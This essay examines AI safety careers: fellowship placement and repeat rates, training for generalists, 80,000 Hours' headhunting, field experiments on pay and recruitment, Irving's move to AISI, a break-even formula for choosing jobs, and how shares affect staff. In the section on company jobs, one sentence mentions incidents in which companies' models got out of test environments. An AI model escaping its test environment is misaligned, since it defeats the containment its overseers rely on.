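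Clay also found that 11% of the people in his data had done another fellowship afterwards. The share was 20% at ERA, which he had considered as prestigious as most of the others, and 7% at MATS. He thinks repeat fellowships are inefficient, because none of the nine programmes is meant to be much more advanced than the rest. One commenter replied that some people may need six months rather than three to change careers. That is reasonable, but someone on a second fellowship still doesn't have a permanent job and is taking a place that a newcomer could have had.

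### Few places for generalists

There is much less training for people who want to run organisations, recruit staff or manage programmes than for researchers. Kairos and Constellation set up a three-month programme for them in Berkeley, the Generator Residency. The first group had 27 residents, according to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*. That is about one resident for every 75 to 90 people completing research fellowships in 2026, although a few other programmes also take generalists. For example, Astra has field-building places, and MATS added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026.

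Residents learn on the job, with advice from experienced generalists and researchers. Some organise workshops or support university groups, and others serve as chiefs of staff at new organisations. This work could give them something finished that an employer can examine, as a paper does for a research fellow.

People who don't get a place have to put together their own training. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Emily Marais, a freelance web designer, describes trying to do this. In late 2025, while she was worrying about AI's effect on her work, a website recommended a video about AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. She read more, took an introductory course on effective altruism and decided to work on AI safety.

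Marais had calls with two advice services, Probably Good and AI Safety Quest. Both told her that the field needed her skills, although she rarely saw them listed on job boards, and encouraged her to focus on volunteering and take a course. She redesigned the events page of one AI safety website and rebuilt another organisation's site, while doing commercial work to support herself. She completed a short BlueDot course and went to a conference in London, where people again said the field needed her skills. After six months she had some promising leads but no confirmed paid work.

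She may have found work soon afterwards, and one person's experience can't show how long a move usually takes. But other readers described similar experiences. Karen Maria Alston, who was also trying to enter the field, wondered whether hiring favoured people who could endure months of uncertainty over those who could contribute most.

Advisers had repeatedly told Marais to write publicly, but Ben West, who wants to hire generalists, would rather see that someone has already succeeded at the kind of work he is hiring for. Another reader thought employers should say they need highly skilled generalists, not just generalists. West replied that this is hard to put in an advert, because asking for highly skilled people mostly tests applicants' confidence. Asking contacts for recommendations, he said, keeps him from hiring outside his own circle.

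Mark Aiken suggested hiring generalists for short projects, such as writing a communications strategy. Employers who paid for these projects would learn as much about candidates as they do from volunteer work, without excluding people who can't afford to work unpaid.

### Headhunting and mid-career advice

Employers can also ask 80,000 Hours to look for candidates. According to its August 2026 job advert, *Headhunting Associate / Specialist*, a headhunter talks to the hiring manager for 15 to 30 minutes, then uses an AI model to write criteria for the job and search a database of more than 16,000 people. The headhunter reviews the top 100 to 300 and sends the best to the hiring manager, whose comments guide the next list.

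In one quarter of 2026, the team ran 187 searches for 79 organisations, and hiring managers contacted suggested candidates more than 2,000 times. Each search takes a headhunter two to five hours, so all 187 would have taken fewer hours than two full-time employees work in a quarter.

The results are modest so far. The service has helped to place more than 40 people since 2025, according to Lucia De Santis of 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours' *Talent Database Lead*, another advert, estimates a one-in-six chance that the list sent to an employer includes the person it eventually hires. About half of the people hired had never been in the database, and the share was closer to two-thirds for the most important searches.

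If the estimates of one in six and one half cover the same searches, about a third of the people hired were in the database but not on the list. 80,000 Hours therefore doesn't know about many suitable people, and doesn't know enough about others to recognise that they fit. It was hiring someone to work on both problems, partly by arranging for fellowships and training programmes to share information about their participants.

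The headhunters could also make the field more dependent on people already in its networks. A civil servant who has never taken a course or had an advice call is unlikely to be in the database. Successif, Probably Good, High Impact Professionals and Consultants for Impact try to reach such experienced people through career advice and events. *List of databases/job boards to source promising job candidates from* includes candidate directories or databases kept by all four, so an employer looking for a head of operations may have to ask several organisations. One team at the Generator Residency was building a shared directory.

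Two other residents were organising a free three-day workshop for experienced professionals who might move into AI safety. Zurek thinks the field needs something much larger that would also give them experience and introduce them to employers. Three days may be enough to decide whether to change careers, but not to gain the experience employers want.

### How much difference do the programmes make?

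Like Horizon's alumni figure, even an accurate placement rate wouldn't show how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend, so many were already strongly motivated.

In a MATS survey of alumni, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. "Possibly" is a weak answer, and people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise. MATS didn't compare the alumni with similar people who hadn't taken part.

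Kidd argued that many people MATS rejects are good researchers or engineers who can't find anything better. In his view, without programmes like MATS, junior researchers would move to a research hub and hope a mentor answered their emails. He made this argument when MATS accepted about 15% of applicants. MATS has since become more selective, and the people it accepts now probably have better alternatives. Kidd also said an independent evaluation would be better than an internal one.

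An evaluator could test MATS the same way as Horizon, by comparing the fellows who barely got in with the 63 or so people on the waiting list for summer 2026. If most people on the waiting list had similar jobs three years later, the fellowship would have made little difference to who entered the field, though it might still have made its fellows better researchers.

Fellowships may teach fellows more, or may just make them look better to employers. When MATS surveyed 123 alumni in 2025, the most common benefit they named was better research or technical skills, with 32 mentions, compared with 30 for a stronger CV, 24 for professional connections and 21 for a mentor's reference. If a fellowship mainly gives someone a better CV and contacts, it may help them get a job that an equally good person would otherwise have had.

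The cost of bringing one extra person into the field depends heavily on these unknowns. MATS's summer 2026 stipend and computing budget come to $27,000 per fellow, or $2.7 million for 100 fellows. Suppose 80 of them stay in the field. If 60 of those 80 would have entered it anyway, the programme has added 20 people at $135,000 each. If only 20 would have, it has added 60 at $45,000 each. These amounts leave out housing, staff and mentors' time. Mentors' time may be the most serious omission because senior researchers are scarce.

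The best evidence of a large effect comes from new organisations, which can create jobs for other people. One alumnus told MATS that Apollo Research would not exist without the programme, and another thought the programme had brought forward the research agenda behind Timaeus by more than a year. These are also personal judgements.

Some effects were negative. One respondent said MATS had made them feel they didn't belong in the AI safety community. Another would probably have become a better engineer by staying in their old job.

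Some alumni also help build more capable models. Clay estimated that 4.5% of the people in his data, or about 30, worked at frontier AI companies but not on their safety teams. MATS lists two early alumni on Anthropic's pretraining team, which does the first and largest stage of model training. Whether this is a failure depends on one's view of the companies, but a funder who wanted only safety research would have to subtract these people from the benefits.

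### Do recruiters encourage too many people?

The number of fellows looks very large compared with the number of jobs. If 80% of the 2026 fellows stayed in the field, it would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people in a year. The most detailed count in 2025 found only about 1,100 full-time equivalents in the whole field. That count was probably too low, and some people complete more than one fellowship, but there aren't enough senior researchers to supervise so many newcomers. Many of the 2026 fellows will probably do independent research, return to university or leave the field.

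Siobhan Ball made the criticism more sharply in *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, after applying for about 25 jobs across the effective altruism movement. She warned that repeated calls to consider an impactful career could look "pyramid-schemey" if the movement couldn't employ the people it attracted. A friend with a mortgage and a child told her that such a career was unrealistic for anyone who couldn't pay for a long job search. Ball also knew a woman who had worked at a leading organisation for eight years and was now competing with newcomers.

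One defence is that a slightly better hire can be worth a lot. A commenter cited a survey in which leaders in the movement estimated how much more valuable their first choice was than their second. The median estimate was $50,000 for junior staff and $225,000 for senior staff. Ball gave little weight to the answers because only seven people responded, and another commenter doubted that hiring methods were accurate enough to tell the two candidates apart. Even if the estimates are right, the employer gets the benefit, while the unsuccessful applicants lose the time they spent applying.

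Conor Barnes of 80,000 Hours replied to Ball that almost all high-impact jobs are outside the movement's organisations. He added that the problems need many more people whether or not those organisations are hiring, and that people can help by earning money to donate.

This is a good answer for people with skills that many employers want. A security engineer who fails to get a job at an AI company can protect a hospital or a power grid, and may have a better chance next time. It is less convincing for someone like Marais, who spent months learning about AI safety organisations, because other employers have little use for that knowledge.

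People can also create their own jobs. In the discussion of *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, Ula Zarosa encouraged those who can handle the stress to start new projects. Several incubators support AI safety organisations, but Zurek says founders usually need credibility to get a place or funding, and they mostly gain it through the same selective research programmes. She guesses that founders start a few dozen organisations a year at most and that many don't survive. If 30 organisations hired five people each, that would be 150 jobs, far fewer than the number of fellows.

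Recruiters could encourage fewer people without losing the ones employers need most. They could advertise less to students who want to do research and more to experienced managers, and tell both groups how many applicants get in and how long a job search usually takes. They could also do more for the people they turn away. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, includes two sample rejection letters that direct applicants to other opportunities and ways to improve. MATS alone could have sent such a letter to about 2,000 people that summer.

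## Does lower pay attract more committed people, or only fewer able ones?

Policymakers often argue that pay for public-spirited work should stay low, so that it attracts people who care about the work itself. This screening argument assumes that committed people will accept less, so a low salary keeps out those who come for the money. Frederico Finan, an economist who studied recruitment in Mexico, told Government Executive (2013) that anyone who takes a job for a penny must love it. The organisers of the programme he studied worried that a very high salary would bring in people interested only in the money.

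But low pay also keeps out able people who have better offers, children or debts. The lowest salary someone will accept is roughly what they could earn elsewhere minus how much pay they would give up for the cause. A salary offer tests only that difference, as these invented candidates show.

| Candidate | Could earn elsewhere | Would give up for the cause | Lowest acceptable salary |
|---|---|---|---|
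| Outstanding, committed, no dependants | $450,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| Outstanding, committed, supports a family | $450,000 | $100,000 | $350,000 |
| Outstanding, indifferent to the cause | $450,000 | $0 | $450,000 |
| Average, indifferent to the cause | $140,000 | $0 | $140,000 |

An employer that offers $150,000 gets only the average candidate who doesn't care about the work. At $250,000 it also gets an outstanding candidate, who must be committed because she is giving up $200,000 a year. At $450,000 all four candidates will accept, so the employer needs another way to tell who cares. Low pay therefore keeps out indifferent people only if they can earn more elsewhere.

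### Do non-profit staff donate part of their wages?

The committed candidates in the table are making what economists call a labour donation. They accept less than their market wage and regard the difference as a gift to a cause they support. *The Moral High Ground* (2007), which covers the heads of Canadian non-profits, credits the idea to Anne Preston. In *The Nonprofit Worker in a For-Profit World* (1989), Preston used two national data sets on American white-collar workers and estimated that non-profits paid managers and professionals about 20% less than businesses did, but clerical and sales staff only about 5% less.

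Later studies disagree about whether there is a pay gap at all. In *Commercialism and Pay in the Nonprofit Sector*, Cui (2019) reports that some studies, including Robert Frank's 1996 work, found lower pay for non-profit lawyers, while others found that non-profit daycare workers earned more than those in businesses. This difference probably doesn't mean that daycare workers care less about their work than lawyers do. *Donative labor effect of the nonprofit pay* describes a study of the whole American economy in which the gaps in different industries and occupations averaged close to zero.

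Even if non-profit workers give up no pay on average, specialists could still give up a lot. DeVaro, Maxwell and Morita (2016) found that non-profits in California paid less than businesses, and that the gap grew with skill. The non-profits also offered more training and benefits, which may make up for part of the gap.

The main difficulty is telling whether people who earn less at non-profits are giving up pay for the cause or are less able. Suppose a non-profit lawyer earns $100,000 and a lawyer at a firm with the same degree and experience earns $150,000. The non-profit lawyer may be giving up $50,000 a year to support the work, or the firm may have turned her down. She may also have accepted lower pay in exchange for shorter hours. Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by following people who move between the sectors, since someone's ability doesn't change much when they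 change jobs. Studies that did this found no significant difference in pay. But people who switch may be unusual, and someone who would take a large pay cut for a cause may never have worked in business, so these studies would miss them.

Another approach is to see what happens when a non-profit suddenly has less money. Temple University's *Do nonprofit CEOs donate labor?* (2025) describes research by Steven Balsam and three colleagues on increases in American minimum wages, which raised non-profits' costs. Many chief executives took a pay cut, and according to The NonProfit Times, the cuts were larger for those the researchers expected to believe more strongly in the cause. This is better evidence than simply comparing salaries, because a chief executive doesn't become less able when the minimum wage rises. But some may have accepted the cut because they had no better job to go to.

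### Three experiments on who applies

Field experiments avoid much of this problem because researchers randomly choose which offer to make in each place. The three best-known ones all concern public or charitable work in poor areas.

*Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) studied a Mexican government programme that was hiring 350 community development agents. The programme recruited in 106 towns and villages, offering 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) in 65 of them and 3,750 pesos in the other 41. The 2,254 applicants took a three-hour test of intelligence, personality and motivation for public service.

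The higher salary attracted abler people. They had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs and scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the intelligence test. They also scored slightly higher on motivation, by 0.09 standard deviations, according to *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials. Applicants reported their own motivation and could have exaggerated it, though Dal Bó and colleagues saw no sign of this.

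Higher pay also helped fill posts. About 43% of candidates accepted a job at the lower salary and 58% at the higher one. When the programme later offered 5,000 pesos to people who had refused 3,750, some accepted. The higher-paying places also had 26% more applicants, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers didn't track the new agents after they started work, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the better-paid ones did better work.

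Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) did measure performance in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, but they varied the advertised career prospects rather than pay. Zambia was recruiting health workers for remote villages. In half of 48 districts, posters advertised a chance to "boost your career" and listed better-paid jobs such as nursing. In the other half, they appealed to people who wanted to serve the community. Neither poster mentioned a salary.

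The researchers wanted to know who applied, not how a promise of promotion affects people at work, so all the recruits trained together for a year and learned about the same career prospects. To check that this worked, the researchers gave each recruit 50 beans to divide among cards that named the benefits of the job. At first, people who had answered the career posters put 16% of their beans on a good future career, compared with 12% for the others. After nearly a year of work, the two groups gave almost the same answers.

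The career posters attracted applicants with better exam results. On average, they also seemed less prosocial, meaning less concerned with helping others, but the difference was not statistically significant. There was no such difference among the applicants with the best exam results, and selection panels mostly chose from this group. As in the table of invented candidates, someone with good alternatives has little reason to apply for a modest job unless they care about the work.

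The people recruited with career posters made 29% more household visits and organised twice as many community meetings. In their districts, 30% more women gave birth at health centres, and about 16% of young children were underweight, compared with 21% in the other districts. The underweight estimate is imprecise on its own, but the health results as a whole clearly favoured the career group. Retention after 18 months was about the same in both groups.

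Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, found a less reassuring result in Uganda. BRAC, a large development charity, was recruiting women for part-time work making health visits and selling soap, medicine and other goods. Earnings varied widely, so leaflets could give different figures for the same job. One version said the women could earn up to 200,000 shillings a month (about $59), another up to 30,000, and a third at least 7,000.

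The leaflets changed how women saw the job. J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* reports that 40% of the comparison group thought making money came before helping the community. The share was about seven percentage points higher among women who saw the highest pay advertised. In a separate group of 4,863 eligible women, the highest advertised pay attracted about three applicants per vacancy and the lowest about two. But women who had volunteered in health work were less likely to apply when they saw the highest pay.

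The women recruited with the lowest figure did more checks on pregnant women and new mothers. After two years, a fifth of them had left, compared with about a third of those who had seen the highest figure (fractions calculated from J-PAL's data). BRAC's recruitment now emphasizes volunteering more and earnings less.

Commitment may not explain the whole difference in departures. Ashraf and colleagues, citing the Ugandan study, describe a 14-point gap between promoters who were unpleasantly surprised by their earnings and those who weren't. A woman who had expected up to 200,000 shillings and earned 20,000 might well leave out of disappointment, however much she cared about her neighbours' health.

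### Why the results seem to disagree

| | Mexico | Zambia | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| What differed between groups | Salary | Career or community message | Earnings figure in the advert |
| Applicants per post | About 6 | About 7 | 2 to 3 |
| How the employer chose | At random above a minimum test score | Panels, mainly on ability | One recruitment officer |
| Effect on applicants' commitment | Slightly higher | No difference among the ablest | Lower |
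| Effect on performance | Not measured | Better | Worse |

The Mexican experiment paid some agents more, while the Ugandan one varied only the pay advertised for the same job. The Ugandan result is therefore good evidence against exaggerating pay in an advert, but much weaker evidence against paying people more.

The employers also differed in how many applicants they could choose from. Zambian panels had about seven per post and could pick able people who also cared. BRAC's officer had only two or three, so losing one committed applicant could easily change who got the job.

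The effect of higher pay also depends on how ability and commitment are related. Dal Bó and colleagues show in a simple model that if the two are unrelated in the population, higher pay lowers the average commitment of applicants, because it attracts people who wouldn't have applied for the cause alone. If abler people also tend to be more committed, higher pay can raise both the ability and the commitment of applicants. Their results from Mexico fit the second case, but it may not hold everywhere.

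Later work hasn't settled the matter. In *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, Voors, Humphreys and colleagues report an experiment with agricultural workers in Sierra Leone. Financial incentives and community monitoring both made a difference, with little sign that they displaced other motives. The researchers had "no good news" on recruitment, so paying people for results may work even where a new way of recruiting them doesn't. The Zambian trial has also drawn criticism. In 2021 James Wintrup used it as an example of the harm that randomised trials can do. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues replied that he had misunderstood it, but the experiment still needs to be repeated to test its findings.

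### What carries over to AI safety

The reasoning behind the Zambian result may apply even better to machine-learning engineers in San Francisco than to Zambian farmers. Ashraf and colleagues expect a similar result only if people know that the job helps others, the employer can recognise ability, and ability earns less in the job than elsewhere. They predict a stronger effect where private employers reward ability highly.

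The third condition clearly holds in government. An engineer who could earn $450,000 at an AI company and accepts the American testing centre's maximum of $197,200 gives up more than half her pay. Government institutes could therefore pay much more, and their ablest applicants would still be people who cared about the work. AISI's technical allowance is a step in this direction. METR's salaries are closer to the companies', so a candidate who chooses METR may mainly be giving up shares. If a non-profit matched the companies' whole package, including shares, accepting its offer would no longer be evidence of commitment.

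Recognising ability is harder. The Zambian panels had exam results, but no exam measures research taste, and even MATS struggles to predict which applicants its mentors will rate highly. An employer that can't tell the best applicants from the rest is choosing partly at random, and Ashraf and colleagues would expect better rewards to make hires somewhat less committed when selection is random. Fellowships and paid trials reduce that risk. Higher pay should therefore be least likely to reduce commitment at employers that already select well.

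The Ugandan warning about what high pay signals probably matters most for people outside the field. Someone with three years in AI safety knows what METR does and won't change her mind because of the salary. A hospital's operations director may never have heard of it, and a very high salary could make her think it is another technology company. An employer can correct that impression with two plain paragraphs about what the organisation does and why.

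Dal Bó and colleagues estimated that a 1% increase in pay would bring in about 2% more recruits, but that figure doesn't carry over to AI safety hiring. Only 14% of their applicants had a job when they applied, while AI safety employers mostly want people who already have good jobs. For a few specialist posts there may be only a dozen suitable people, and raising the salary won't quickly double that number.

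AI safety employers also compete with each other for staff. Zambian villages recruited their own residents, so a successful poster in one village took nobody from the next. An AI safety organisation that raises its pay may just hire from another, as OpenAI did when it took its Head of Preparedness from Anthropic. A pay increase helps the field as a whole only if it brings in someone from outside, keeps someone who would have left, or moves someone to a job where they can do more good.

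An evaluator's performance is also harder to observe. A supervisor can count household visits, but may never learn that an evaluator softened a finding. This makes commitment more valuable in evaluation than in many other jobs. But a badly paid evaluator has more to gain from pleasing a company that might hire her, so the value of commitment doesn't by itself justify low pay.

No AI safety employer seems to have run an experiment of this kind. An employer could borrow the Zambian design by running two adverts for the same job, one leading with the salary and the other with the organisation's purpose, and paying everyone hired the same. A single organisation hires too few people to learn much from this, but a job board with thousands of postings could run the experiment with many employers at once.

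### Should non-profits pay market salaries?

AI safety and effective altruism non-profits have made very different choices about how closely their pay should follow the market. METR compares its salaries with those of AI companies, while Horizon sets its fellows' pay with government salaries in mind.

One argument for higher pay is that it can free up time for work. Suppose a $40,000 rise lets a researcher pay for childcare and a flat near the office, and she works eight more hours a week as a result. Over 46 weeks that is 368 hours, at about $109 each. The rise is worthwhile if an hour of her work is worth more than that, but the money is wasted if she would have found the time anyway. Many people would also spend the extra money on things that don't free up time.

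Better pay should also help keep people. When an experienced researcher leaves, the organisation loses her work, and someone else has to stop supervising to find and train a replacement. In a field that is short of supervisors, this may cost more than the pay rise that would have kept her. The high dropout rate in Uganda isn't evidence against this, because the women who saw the highest pay figure weren't actually paid more.

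The third argument for higher pay is that more people could afford to apply. In the table of invented candidates, the committed researcher with a family needs $100,000 more than the one without, although they are equally good. She won't apply to a non-profit that pays $250,000, so the non-profit may conclude that committed people don't need more.

However, salaries come out of donations. A rise of $50,000 for each of METR's 35 staff would cost $1.75 million a year, enough for the stipends and computing budgets of about 65 MATS fellows. An employer also can't easily offer a recruit more without raising the pay of colleagues who would have stayed anyway.

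How much this matters depends on whether money or people are scarcer. Grantmakers are so scarce that $1.75 million may have no other good use this year. That could change quickly if donations fell, and salaries are harder to cut than to raise. A small non-profit that relies on ordinary donors also has to explain why they should fund salaries several times their own.

The objection about motives is more persuasive for some jobs than for others. A payroll manager who is there for the money may still run an excellent payroll, but a research director with the same motive might continue a project because it funds her salary, even after the evidence no longer supports it. Employers can look for signs of this in what candidates have done before, which is a more direct test than offering a low salary and seeing who accepts.

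Some of the tension would disappear if a non-profit offered everyone the market rate and let them turn down part of it. A researcher without dependants could take $250,000 and one with a family $350,000. This would make the labour donation explicit and let each person decide how much to give. But junior staff might feel obliged to give up some pay if their director did, so the organisation would need to keep these choices private.

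AI companies bid up pay much more for researchers than for operations staff, so a non-profit that matches market pay for both may pay a researcher more than twice as much as the person who runs the organisation. Preston found, as did DeVaro and colleagues, that in ordinary non-profits the pay gap with business tends to be widest for the most skilled staff. This keeps salaries within the organisation closer together, an effect that a non-profit loses when it starts to match market pay for researchers.

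In an organisation with 15 researchers on $350,000 and five operations staff on $150,000, paying everyone the researchers' salary would cost another $1 million a year. The organisation may be able to afford to narrow the gap, which would be fairer and could help it recruit experienced heads of operations, who are already hard to find. A non-profit that pays whatever it takes to hire researchers but bases its operations salaries on what other charities pay may struggle to fill its operations posts.

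## When is it worth accepting lower pay for more influence?

Most candidates can't change what an employer pays, so they have to decide whether a job is worth the pay cut. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for AISI at the end of 2023. He wrote two essays about the move, one in his first year at AISI and one as he was leaving.

### Why Irving moved to government

Irving had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined AISI. *Why I joined AISI* gives two main reasons for his move. He thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, so governments needed to understand the risks and help companies coordinate. He also expected to have much more impact at AISI than on a company's safety team, because technical work close to policy had an even worse shortage of people, especially senior researchers. All but one of the people he consulted thought AISI was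 the better choice.

The move was also a personal relief for Irving. Safety research at a company can speed up AI progress as well as reduce its risks. He believed the benefits outweighed the faster progress in many cases, but he found the argument uncomfortable to live with.

His later essay, *Reflections on AISI*, gives examples of influence. In his first few days, he helped with the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, promises that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in South Korea. More recently, several governments took an interest in AISI's results on Anthropic's Mythos model. Irving says much of the activity happens behind the scenes, so outsiders can't check it. He doesn't say what he changed in the Seoul wording or whether a colleague would have made the same changes. Both essays encourage readers to apply to AISI, so he had a reason to describe the job favourably.

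Irving later changed his mind about research outside the companies. When he left DeepMind to advise officials, he thought he was giving up technical safety research, because a company's scale and access to the newest models made it a better place for most of the research he wanted to do. He now calls this "a bad take". Some experiments need a company's access, such as those with training at full scale. But he thinks company safety teams pursue a narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink, and that independent researchers can try others.

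Someone who works at a company may easily make the same mistake, because they see every day what its access makes possible. Candidates also can't learn from a job advert how a job will change after they take it. At first, about 80% of Irving's technical advice concerned safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. By the end, about 80% of it was spread across most of AISI's research teams.

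Irving left in 2026 for family reasons and moved back to the San Francisco Bay Area, though he planned to keep advising AISI. The two essays give his reasons for taking a government job but not his salary, so they don't show how much pay he gave up. His new employer is Resolution, a non-profit he co-founded to work on aligning AI systems much more capable than people. He told 80,000 Hours in an interview that Resolution could pay researchers well, so leaving a company doesn't always mean a large pay cut.

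### What the government job has to be worth

A candidate can compare two jobs by valuing everything in donations. If she thinks a year of her work would do as much good as a $500,000 gift to the best AI safety charity she knows, that work is worth $500,000. The values are guesses, but writing them down shows which ones decide the answer. The government job does more good if:

p × G × (1 − r) > K + D

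- G is the value of a year of her work in the government job, if officials listen.
- p is the chance that the post keeps its influence.
- r is how good the next candidate would be, as a share of her own performance.
- K is what she would add at the company compared with the next candidate there.
- D is what she could donate from the extra pay.

Suppose a security researcher in San Francisco has two offers. The American testing centre offers its maximum of $197,200, and Anthropic offers $320,000, the minimum it advertised for a cyber red teamer. The difference is $122,800 a year. If she is single, federal and Californian taxes would take roughly 45% of that, leaving about $68,000. But Americans can deduct gifts to charity from their taxable income, so she could donate about $115,000 and still have as much to live on as in the government job.

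The remaining numbers are invented. If her work at Anthropic is worth $500,000 a year and the next candidate would be 80% as good, she adds $100,000 a year by taking the job. With the donation, the company job is worth $215,000 to the world. If the next candidate for the government job is also 80% as good and the post is certain to keep its influence, she breaks even when a year of that work is worth $215,000 divided by 0.2, or $1,075,000. A year in government therefore has to do a little more than twice as much good as a year at the company.

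The table shows how the break-even value of G changes.

| Next candidate for the government job | Post certain to keep its influence | 50% chance | 25% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% as good | $2,150,000 | $4,300,000 | $8,600,000 |
| 80% as good | $1,075,000 | $2,150,000 | $4,300,000 |
| 50% as good | $430,000 | $860,000 | $1,720,000 |
| Nobody, so the post stays empty | $215,000 | $430,000 | $860,000 |

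The choice depends heavily on how good the next candidate is. If the post would otherwise stay empty, the researcher should take it even if the work is worth less than half as much as the company job. If someone 90% as good would fill it, the work has to be worth more than four times as much as the company job. Irving's point about the shortage of senior technical people near policy amounts to a claim that the next candidate would be much less good than someone like him, which may not be true for a junior applicant.

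Candidates may also overestimate how much better they are than the person who would otherwise be hired. Even with a structured interview, an employer picks the better of two candidates only about 64% of the time. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) reasonably argues that an offer is still some evidence that the candidate is better.

The small survey of effective altruism leaders provides a rough check, with medians of $225,000 for a first-choice senior hire and $50,000 for a first-choice junior hire. If these are yearly values, the senior hire would just pass the $215,000 test and the junior hire would clearly fail it.

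The calculation leaves out shares. If Anthropic also gave the researcher shares worth $300,000 a year (an invented figure) and she donated those too, D would rise to roughly $400,000 and the break-even value to $2.5 million. If she would spend the extra pay instead of donating it, D is zero. The government job then does more good if it is worth more than $500,000, but she would have about $68,000 a year less to spend. Anyone who uses donations to justify the higher salary should be fairly sure they will donate.

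People disagree most about K. Someone who thinks working at a frontier AI company is harmful should make K negative. If her extra contribution there did $100,000 worth of harm, the right-hand side would fall to $15,000, and a government job worth only $75,000 would be enough. So two people with identical offers can reach opposite conclusions even if they agree about the pay, the post and the next candidate.

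### Work at a company, stay outside or donate?

80,000 Hours calls its advice on working at frontier AI companies "complicated". It thinks some safety, governance and security jobs there are among the most useful in the world, because staff can use better models and more computing power, and have direct contact with the people who set company policy. It advises against most other jobs, including sales, marketing and making models more capable, unless the applicant has great confidence in the company's leaders. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work that mainly speeds up progress towards AI that would transform society.

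This advice draws on three surveys of people 80,000 Hours considers knowledgeable, but it was last substantially updated in August 2024, before the incidents in which companies' models got out of test environments. 80,000 Hours also discloses that the co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, which is a good reason to compare its view of the companies with other people's.

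Some critics think the advice is too permissive. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that one group believes it is never acceptable to speed up AI while nobody has a plan to make it safe. Others have objected to it listing OpenAI jobs at all, which they see as free recruitment for a reckless company. Another complaint is that 80,000 Hours made company jobs respectable and so drew ethically motivated people away from universities and government, where they could have been independent critics. It does recommend METR, Apollo Research, AISI and AISI's American counterpart as alternatives.

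People who share the same fears still disagree about where to work. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Coxon took the lack of a plan as a reason to leave, but someone in Hubinger's job could equally take it as a reason to stay and help make one.

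Company staff can have influence without resigning. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* says that OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and got useful clarifications and commitments. It urges people in such jobs to use their influence now because that influence may soon disappear. But its other examples are people who left OpenAI. Jade Leung went to AISI, and Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had also left OpenAI.

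The third choice is to earn more and give it away, which Conor Barnes suggests for people who can't get a job in the field. Anthropic's founders have made the largest pledges of this kind. According to Fortune (2026), all seven have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, which would be roughly $21 billion based on its January estimate of about $3.7 billion each. Other employees have pledged shares that could be worth billions more, and the company says it will match their gifts.

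These promises make an ordinary employee's donation less valuable. The researcher's $115,000 would cover the stipends and computing budgets of about four MATS fellows. That is useful, but if billions of dollars arrive while funders are already short of grantmakers, the best projects will probably get money without her donation. If each donated dollar did half as much good, the break-even value in the main example would fall from $1,075,000 to about $790,000.

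But promised money doesn't always arrive. When the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, so did a fund that had been supporting AI safety. Small donors can also help projects that large funders won't support or that need money within days. Donating is still a good choice for someone who knows of such projects, but a weaker one for someone who would only add to what the largest foundations already give.

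### How shares affect staff

Shares make leaving harder because employees receive them gradually, or "vest" them, and usually lose any unvested shares when they leave. The loss grows if the company does well. Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion to $380 billion by February 2026, according to Fortune and Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Someone with unvested shares worth $300,000 at the lower valuation would have had about $620,000 at stake at the higher one, ignoring dilution from new shares. 80,000 Hours says some people stay longer than they think they should because of these "golden handcuffs".

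Companies can also use shares to control what people say after they leave. Before May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company or reveal that they had signed. OpenAI dropped the practice after a public outcry.

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have started to vest. Coxon said he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which makes his warnings more credible. But he was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to, and said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors.

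Jacob Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. The shares don't seem to have softened his views, since he accused both OpenAI and the company he resigned from of acting irresponsibly, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. But they may have made resigning easier to afford. A new graduate with a large student debt and no shares from an earlier employer would have taken a bigger personal risk by resigning after four months.

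Shares can also influence people who don't intend to leave. Suppose a safety researcher owns $2 million of shares and has to advise on whether to delay a launch. If a delay would cut the company's value by 5%, recommending it costs her $100,000. That could bias her advice even if she sincerely believes it doesn't, because people are poor judges of their own biases. Promising to donate the shares would remove her personal financial stake, but she may still want the company's value to rise so that her charities get more.

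Taking cash instead of shares would remove that problem, but colleagues could still influence how staff think. 80,000 Hours reports that some people it consulted warned against company jobs because staff can come to see the risks as their co-workers do. It recommends keeping friends and savings outside the company.

People who move to government face legal rules about the shares they own. The American testing centre requires yearly disclosure, and US criminal law generally bars federal officials from working on matters that would directly affect their finances. An official with Anthropic shares may therefore have to stay out of decisions about the company, obtain a waiver or sell. If she has to sell, the government can issue a certificate that lets her postpone capital gains tax, as long as she reinvests the money in Treasury bonds or diversified funds. In Britain, the Civil Service Management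 Code requires officials to declare shares whose value they could raise through their position, and to follow their department's instructions about keeping or selling them.

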